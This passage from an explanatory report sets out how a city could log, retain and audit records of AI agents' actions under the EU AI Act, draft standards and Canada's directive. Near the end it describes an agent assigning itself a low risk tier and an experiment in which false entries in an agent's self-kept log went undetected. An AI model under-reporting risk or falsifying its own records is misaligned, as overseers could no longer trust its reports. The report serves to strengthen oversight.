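Cooley also lists a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Modulos, which sells compliance software, says this extension covers only systems in service before the new dates. The narrower reading looks right, because the extension is in Article 111, which is about systems already on the market. The duties would apply immediately if the city introduced its agent in 2028, but if it did so in early 2027, it would have until August 2030 unless a significant design change brought the date forward. Agents often receive new models every few months, and a new model could count as such a change, so the city shouldn't count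 on the extra time.

### Is six months long enough?

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An appeal can easily take longer. With invented but realistic time limits, the resident's case might run as follows:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads her file and recommends refusal |
| 20 | The city refuses the claim |
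| 62 | Her six weeks to object end |
| 146 | The city rejects her objection after 12 weeks |
| about 183 | The six-month minimum ends |
| 188 | Her six weeks to go to court end |

A city that deleted its logs after the six-month minimum would do so five days before her last chance to appeal, and the court might not hear the case for another year. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose. The city should count that period from the end of the last appeal period, not from the agent's run, and stop deletion as soon as someone objects. The GDPR's storage limits allow this.

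Deleting each case on its own schedule can still destroy evidence that other people need. A resident who believes the agent treats single mothers more harshly would need other people's claims to prove it. The city could keep coded reasons and outcomes for all claims for several years and delete the bank statements much sooner. Even coded data may identify someone in a small city, so access would have to remain restricted.

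### What do the draft standards add?

Two draft standards, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, would give developers more specific instructions. The European draft refers to the international one.

Under the draft in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), developers choose which events to detect and log according to risk. The draft groups the triggers for logging into three categories, which for the housing agent might include:

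| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Operation | A caseworker asks for a recommendation and receives one |
| Automated monitoring | A claim is unlike any that the developer tested |
| Human oversight | An official overrides the agent |

Entries typically contain a time, a source, a type of event and the data itself. VDE's summary of the required contents focuses on errors, including error codes, retries and recovery steps. An agent that applies last year's savings limit produces no error code, so the city would have to add the rule and its version to the entry.

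The draft also requires developers to justify in writing how they chose which events to log, how privacy limited what they logged, and how the system behaves if the log's memory overloads. An auditor could then tell a deliberate omission from a fault. The draft's introduction acknowledges that nobody can fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good reason to revise the list of events after the first few appeals.

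CEN, the European standards committee, has drafted a better retention rule than the Act's fixed minimum. Under its *AI trustworthiness framework*, if any harm the developer has identified is irreversible, the logs must last until people can identify that harm and attribute it. Retention therefore depends on how long the harm takes to detect. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the person affected is unaware of it, so harm to a resident who never learns why she lost her home could still affect how long the provider keeps the logs.

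The European draft defines traceability by what a regulator or provider needs to verify, which is that the system ran as approved and within its intended purpose. An agent can meet both conditions and still misread a bank statement. The ISO/IEC draft at least lists user redress among the possible objectives of logging. A city that followed both standards would probably have good evidence about its system but might still have too little about an individual refusal.

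Neither standard was final in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international one had just reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment on 28 May. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the European standard, about six months before the duties begin. Following that standard would create a presumption of compliance with the Act only after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The first standard approved for the Act covers quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

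### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has regulated automated decisions since 2019. Its rules cover systems that support a decision as well as those that make one, so they would cover an agent that only makes recommendations. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes four impact levels, based partly on how long the effects last and whether they are reversible.

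| Level | Typical effects | Who may make the final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system | None |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board |

Requirements for peer review, public notice, explanations and staff training also increase with the level, but record-keeping requirements do not. The directive's 2023 text requires departments to document automated decisions at every level, and this requirement doesn't refer to the appendix that sets the rising duties. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending the requirement to assessments and adding a record of complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides,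 also at every level.

This seems a sensible division, since basic records cost far less than expert reviews and human decisions. The level still affects the records indirectly. At lower levels, a department may publish a general explanation of common results, but at higher levels it has to tell each person who is refused a benefit why, which it can do only if it has kept the reasons.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about impact, which include reversibility and duration, account for 52 of those points. Oddly, a system with the maximum impact score and no other points would score 31%, which is only Level II.

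Good records can also lower the level. Audit trails count towards a separate score for safeguards, and a department that earns at least 80% of those points has 15% deducted from its risk score:

```
without the deduction:  90 / 169           = 53%   Level III
with the deduction:     90 × 0.85 / 169    = 45%   Level II
```

In this example, the deduction removes the requirement for a person to make the final decision. An audit trail doesn't make a wrong refusal easier to reverse, so it's a weak reason to drop human review. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, so unknown risks are scored as low. For risk questions, the city should instead assume the higher-risk answer until it finds out.

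### The housing-benefit recommendation

Suppose the savings limit is €16,000 and the agent recommends refusing the claim because the resident has €17,200. With invented identifiers, the city's record might be:

```
claim:       HB-3051, savings on 3 March
fact:        €17,200 in savings
evidence:    bank statement, page 2, line 14, with its hash
rule:        savings limit of €16,000, section 7, version of 1 January
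exceptions:  compensation payments don't count; agent found none
file:        9 documents, of which the agent opened 6 (listed)
draft:       "refuse", with run identifier and model version
review:      official's name, documents opened, finding in own words
decision:    final letter, changes from the draft, date, appeal deadline
```

The lines on exceptions and unopened documents matter most if the agent was wrong. One of the three unopened documents might be a letter confirming that €3,000 of the resident's savings was compensation for an accident. Without that €3,000, her savings come to €14,200, which is below the limit. A record that listed only the evidence for refusal would look complete, and her lawyer might never learn that the city had the letter.

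The city should save the agent's draft separately from the final letter. If the official reads the compensation letter and approves the claim, comparing the two versions shows what the review changed. If the official refuses the claim for a different reason than the agent gave, the city has to defend the reason in the letter. The agent's stated reasoning may not be what led to its recommendation, but the official chose a specific reason and can answer questions about it.

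The record should include the rule's version because benefit limits often change in January, and a link to the current rules would mislead anyone who followed it a year later. The city should also keep the exact model input under restricted access until the appeal period ends, in case an engineer needs to rerun the recommendation.

### Can a log make a rubber stamp look like oversight?

If an official approves 60 recommendations in an hour, the log will contain 60 approvals, each with a name and time. An auditor may see a person in charge of every decision, though nobody could have read 60 files in that hour. The minimum fields for biometric identification have the same weakness, since they record who verified a match but not what they looked at.

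Adding fields helps only up to a point. The city could record which documents the official opened and for how long, but an official under pressure can leave every document open without reading it. If the software requires a written finding, some people will paste the same sentence each time. More detail could make things worse, because a record with a dozen completed fields looks more convincing than a bare approval, even if the review was no more careful.

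The objection is right that a log can't prove that someone thought about a case. The city can get better evidence by testing whether its reviews catch mistakes. It could ask other officials to decide a random sample of claims without seeing the agent's recommendations. Suppose these blind decisions suggest that the agent is wrong in 5% of cases, while the regular reviewers change only 1% of its recommendations:

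```
per 1,000 claims:  50 wrong recommendations
                   10 changed by reviewers
                   at most 10 / 50 = 20% of mistakes caught
```

The blind decisions will contain mistakes too, so this is an estimate. But it is much more informative about the reviews than a 1% override rate alone, which could equally mean that the agent is nearly always right. Canada's published assessment of a model that prioritises employment insurance work lists a related safeguard, randomised manual spot checks.

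Some log entries are good evidence that a review was careless, though none can prove that a review was careful. CEN's draft counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so the software could log "refusal sent, bank statement not opened by reviewer" and hold the letter until someone opens the statement. An official can defeat this check with one click, but it would catch the most careless approvals with almost no extra effort.

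The city could also have the official write a finding before the recommendation appears. At five minutes per claim, this would take about 83 hours for every 1,000 claims. The city might require it only for refusals and cuts, where a mistake would harm the resident.

### Which parts of a council paper did AI write?

Provenance records for policies, rules and board papers usually work better by section than by individual reason. Councillors question and amend a paper section by section, and each section normally has an officer who answers for it. Councillors would learn very little from the words "prepared with AI assistance" on the cover. Word-by-word attribution would soon become meaningless as officers edited each other's sentences.

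Suppose the agent helps prepare a paper on higher parking charges:

| Section | How it came about | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of 340 public responses | The agent wrote it and an officer checked it | Which responses the agent received, and examples behind each summarised view |
| Income forecast | An officer wrote it using the agent's formulas | The formulas, assumptions and source figures |
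| Options | The agent proposed five and the director kept two | The three discarded options and who dropped them |
| Text of the new rule | The agent drafted it and a lawyer edited it | Every version, with exact changes |

A serious error is easiest to miss in the summary of responses. If a size limit cut off the agent's input after 280 of 340 responses, the summary would read just as smoothly, but the last 60 people would have had no influence. Councillors would learn more from a note that the agent received only 280 of the 340 responses than from a note that AI wrote the section. The discarded options also matter because whoever chooses which options reach the council can decide much of the outcome.

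The text of the rule needs a more detailed record than the other sections because changing one word can change the rule's effect. If "must waive the charge for disabled drivers" became "may waive", the council would want to know who made the change and whether it happened before the vote. The city should therefore record a hash of the version the council adopted and compare it with a hash of the version it publishes.

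The council is responsible for the rule it adopts, whoever drafted it, but it may not know whether anyone checked the supporting sections. Each section should therefore name the officer who reviewed it. This record also matters under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility. Cooley confirms that the 2026 amendments kept Article 50's start date of 2 August 2026 for new systems. If the city can't show who reviewed the summary of responses, it should label that section as AI-generated.

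## How should an organisation write and test its policy?

The login change, the supplier payment and the housing recommendation all need different records, so the city needs a written capture policy that sets which actions its software records, in what detail, and how long the records are kept. The city can write the policy by starting from the questions people may later ask, and test it by trying to answer those questions from the records of past actions.

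### Start with the questions

The security engineers, accountants, caseworkers and lawyers who would use the records should supply the questions. Old complaints and audit findings will suggest more. Each question has to be specific enough for a record to settle. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that is too vague to audit. An auditable claim needs a policy, a set of actions, obtainable records with named writers, and a rule for reaching a verdict. With invented details, the city could write:

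```
claim as stated:  "An officer approves every large payment."
policy:           payment rules, version 4: a finance officer approves
                  each payment above €10,000 before the agent sends it
actions:          all supplier payments by the agent, 1-31 March
records:          approvals (written by the approval system)
                  payments (written by the bank)
verdict:          contradicted  if any payment above €10,000 has no
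                                approval in a complete approval log
                  supported     if the bank's list is complete and every
                                payment above €10,000 has an approval
                  undecidable   otherwise; name the missing record
```

One unapproved payment contradicts the claim that every payment was approved, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no payment is missing from the list. Zhao proves that the records of the agent and the team running it cannot provide that evidence alone, because they would look the same if the team had left out an unapproved payment. The list of payments therefore comes from the bank.

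The agent also needs its own login at the bank. In Zhao's worked example, a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person might have used the same account, so an auditor can't tell who sent the fourth.

Some useful questions are about the alternatives a system rejected. *Brain API* (2026) poses six questions about a system's decision to accept a request, and finds that an ordinary log of acceptances and rejections leaves four unanswered. Two of the four are what the alternatives were and why the system rejected them. The paper proposes a system that records alternatives, so its choice of questions favours that system, but councillors could well ask the same two questions about a policy paper.

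### Turn each question into fields

For each question, the city should list the facts needed to settle it, including when something has gone wrong, and name the system that will record each fact. Nian and colleagues showed that one missing fact can leave a question undecided.

The approval field needs particular care because a chat log may show only that somebody using the account clicked a button. In Zhao's example, a user appears to confirm an email in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. The city should accept only approvals that come from its approval system and include the amount and the account number. An officer could approve a list of payments at once, as long as the list contains those details.

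### Set a minimum for every action

The city has to decide what counts as an action. Nian and colleagues include tool calls, outside requests, file operations, database queries, approvals and delegations, but not every internal state of the model. Several recent proposals list the facts to record about each action.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format with twelve mandatory fields. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests a shorter record to which organisations can add fields. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails* gives a basic list.

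| Proposal | Facts in every record | What the city would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Record, session and agent identifiers, agent version, time, type and details of the action, outcome, how well the agent's identity was verified, link to and hash of the previous record, whether the entry came before or after the action | Readable arguments and the model version |
| Brömme | Event identifier and type, actor, other agent or person involved, policy version, time, previous record, content hash, relevance, signatures | Readable arguments, the outcome and the model version |
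| AWS | Time, trace, agent, session, type of operation, reason for the decision, outcome | Readable arguments, the approval, and the policy and model versions |

None of these lists requires a readable record of a payment's amount or the account that received it. Sharif's draft stores a tool's arguments only as a hash, for privacy. In its example of a £500 transfer, an auditor can read the amount only because it also appears in an optional field for estimated cost, and can't read the recipient's account. The city would need a separate store for readable data, which the format allows, linked by the record's identifier.

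Sharif's best addition is the field that shows whether the software wrote an entry before or after the action. For high-risk systems, the draft requires one entry before any action that moves money or changes an outside system, and another afterwards. If the software crashed between the two, the city would still know that the agent had been about to pay. The draft estimates that 10,000 records a day take up 3.6 to 7.2 GB a year. At that rate, one record for each of the city's 200,000 daily tool calls would need 72 to 144 GB a year.

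*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes separate records for conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. The permission records are worth copying because, read in order, they show what the agent was allowed to do at any moment, and they can identify the person who raised its spending limit.

The documents by Sharif and by Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, which are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not adopted either as a standard, and each expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and the IETF declined in July. Sharif's draft gives August 2026 as the start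 of the EU's logging duties for high-risk systems, although the EU had already postponed them, so the city shouldn't rely on the draft's legal summary.

### Add detail and triggers

Brömme describes three ways for an action to qualify for capture:

- Mandatory capture covers approvals, refusals, powerful tool calls, access to outside systems and exceptions to policy.
- Risk-based capture covers signs of trouble, such as repeated failed calls, conflicting recommendations or departures from the usual steps.
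- Nominated capture lets a component called the historian pick out discussions that may matter later.

The model is conceptual, and Brömme hasn't tested it. The historian is its riskiest part, because if it misjudges what is important, it could leave out evidence that an investigator needs. Brömme proposes recording the historian's choices and reasons, and checking a sample of what it left out. The city could add a simpler safeguard by letting such a component add detail but never remove it.

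Above the minimum, the city can decide how much detail to record for each kind of action by comparing the expected benefit of that detail with its cost. Triggers then determine when the software saves the full detail from its temporary buffer.

### Set retention and access, and name an owner

AWS sets retention by purpose, with 7 to 14 days for debugging logs, 30 to 90 days for operational logs and one to seven years for compliance logs. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. These periods are easy to administer, but the city should base its own on appeal deadlines and how long past problems took to detect.

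AWS also recommends removing personal data before it reaches storage. That is right for most of what a mailbox search returns, but an automatic filter might delete an account number that an accountant needs. The policy should list the few fields that the filter must keep and the staff who may read them.

Several organisations have to cooperate to make the policy work. The company that builds the agent has to make inputs, tool calls, arguments and results available to a recorder. The city decides which of them to keep, protects the records and responds to alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records linked.

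One named official should own the policy, approve exceptions and number each new version. This official shouldn't belong to the team that runs the agent. Brömme recommends separating the people and systems that operate agents from those that record and audit them, and notes that a small organisation can approximate this separation with separate keys or an outside auditor. The official needs authority to stop an agent when its recorder fails.

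### An illustration for the city's three actions

The table shows how the entries might look. It is an illustration, not a tested standard, and the law may require longer retention.

| | Login code change | Supplier payment | Housing recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Commit, with one run per commit | Tool call and its arguments | Each reason for the recommendation |
| Fields beyond the minimum | Diff, task, tests, build provenance, deployment times, conversation | Order, invoice hash, amount, account number and its source | Fact, evidence, rule version, exceptions, documents opened and unopened, draft and final letter |
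| Before-state | Previous version in Git, plus a backup before any database change | Old supplier register entry, if the agent changes it | Claim and benefit payments as they stood before the decision |
| Approval record | Two reviewers, tied to the commit | Officer's signature over the payment order | Official's name, documents opened and finding in own words |
| Retention | Conversation for two years, the rest while the code is in use | Documents for six months, tool calls for two years, payment and approval for longer | Documents until the last appeal period ends, coded reasons for several years |
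| Trigger for more detail or longer retention | Somebody overrides a failed test, or the agent edits files outside its task | New account number, name mismatch or blocked call | Objection, override or unopened evidence |

### Where a tiered policy breaks down

An agent that chooses its own tier can put a dangerous action in the lowest one. Sharif's format has an optional risk score between 0 and 1, assigned by the agent. An agent deceived by a forged invoice would probably give the payment a low score. The gateway between the agent and the bank should therefore set the tier, based on the tool, amount and recipient. The agent could ask for a higher tier but not a lower one.

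The gateway should write the record too. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

Thresholds create a different weakness, because someone could split the €48,200 invoice into five payments of €9,640 to keep each one below the €10,000 limit. The gateway can catch this by adding up recent payments for each purchase order and each recipient's account. The second payment would bring the total to €19,280, so the gateway would save full detail and ask for approval. It would also flag legitimate payments, such as €3,000 a week for a cleaning contract, but the officer could approve the whole contract once. A fraudster who used several orders and accounts might still avoid detection, which is a good reason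 to check some small payments at random.

A tool's name may also be a poor guide to what is at stake. The same email tool can send a meeting reminder or a resident's bank statement, so the policy should set the tier by the tool's arguments and target. Zhao's example policy does this by requiring approval only for emails that leave the firm with an attachment. This approach doesn't work for a tool that runs scripts, because the gateway may not be able to determine what a script will do. The city should put such calls in the strictest tier unless the script runs in a test environment with no real data or outside access.

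### When several companies hold the records

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Each company may have a complete log of its own part, but without a link between the logs, she can't find out which agent made the mistake. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every participant pass on a shared identifier and record its own part.

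Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, used software to score how much of each decision could be reconstructed from the records of 120 invented agent runs. The average was 82.3% when a run stayed within one system and 68.0% when it crossed into others. These scores are somewhat too high because the software counted the model's hidden reasoning as fully recovered in every run. Without that item, the averages would be about 79% and 63%. The gap also depends on how Solozobov designed the runs, so it isn't an estimate of the gap in real companies.

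A shared identifier doesn't help if a company refuses to hand over its records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that outside investigators often depend on AI providers' voluntary cooperation. The city's contracts should require suppliers to pass on the identifier, keep their records for as long as the city keeps its own, and hand them over by a fixed deadline. The city should also save what it sends and receives, since Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't force a service to record what it did.

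The identifier also creates a privacy risk, because companies could use it to connect a resident's activity across services. The city can give each company a different identifier and keep the list that connects them.

### Running an audit drill

An audit drill tests whether people can answer the listed questions from the records. For supplier payments, the city could run it like this:

1. Choose 40 past payments at random from the bank's statements. Include some old enough to have passed each deletion date.
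2. Give the questions to somebody who didn't build the recorder and has only the access that a real auditor would have.
3. For each question, note the answer or "undecidable", the missing fact and the time taken.
4. Check the answers against what the bank, the supplier and the finance officer can confirm.

The payments should come from the bank because a sample from the agent's log could never include a payment that the log had missed. The bank's list also lets the city calculate coverage, for which Brömme gives a simple formula:

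```
C = expected events found in the record / expected events

with 300 payments at the bank, 294 of them in the log:
C = 294 / 300 = 98%
```

Even 98% would leave six payments to investigate. The city should also check the log for payments that the bank never made.

Step 4 matters because a confident answer can be wrong. If the approval system has lost an hour of data, "undecidable" is the right answer for a payment made in that hour, and "unapproved" would be a false accusation. Zhao proposes a stricter test that starts with complete records containing known violations. The tester deletes fields or whole records, counts the correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false accusations, and measures the time per check. Zhao hasn't run this test, but the city could run it on copies of its records.

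No organisation appears to have published an audit drill on its own agents' records. Solozobov comes closest, with a five-level scale whose fourth level requires testing records against a set of questions. The lower levels are defined partly by expected, not measured, answer times, which range from days or weeks when staff gather evidence by hand to minutes or hours when software captures the right fields. Solozobov's trial used 140 invented scenarios and no production records. Reconstruction scores ranged from 53.6% for groups of agents working across systems to 100% for ordinary software without an agent.

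### What should change after a drill?

With invented results, the city's drill might lead to these changes:

| Question about each payment | Decided | Median time | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an officer approve it beforehand? | 40 of 40 | 3 minutes | None |
| Where did the account number come from? | 28 of 40 | 25 minutes | Save the register entry and its version with each payment |
| Which other payments used the same register entry? | 39 of 40 | 2 hours | Prepare a saved search, and find out why one failed |
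| What else did the mailbox search return? | 40 of 40 | 2 minutes | Consider deleting this list sooner |

The city should report each question separately, because the average of 92% would hide the 12 of 40 payments whose account number nobody could trace. Solozobov similarly sets an organisation's overall level by its weakest result among the areas the questions test.

If the records can't answer a question, the city has reason to add the missing fact. If the fact is there but takes hours to find, the city needs better search tools, such as the saved queries that AWS recommends. Two hours may be fine for a yearly audit but far too slow when the bank is trying to stop a fraudster from withdrawing the money. The city should also add detail when a real investigation raises a question the policy didn't anticipate, and repeat the drill after any major change to the agent or its tools.

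Even if an auditor can decide all 40 payments in a random sample, as many as 7% of all payments could still plausibly be undecidable.

The city needs stronger evidence to remove detail than to add it. It could remove a field from copies of the records and repeat the drill with a different auditor. If the second auditor answers as accurately and as quickly as the first, the field may be unnecessary for those questions, but it might still help with a question that nobody has thought of. The city should therefore shorten the retention period for bulky or private content before it stops capturing it.
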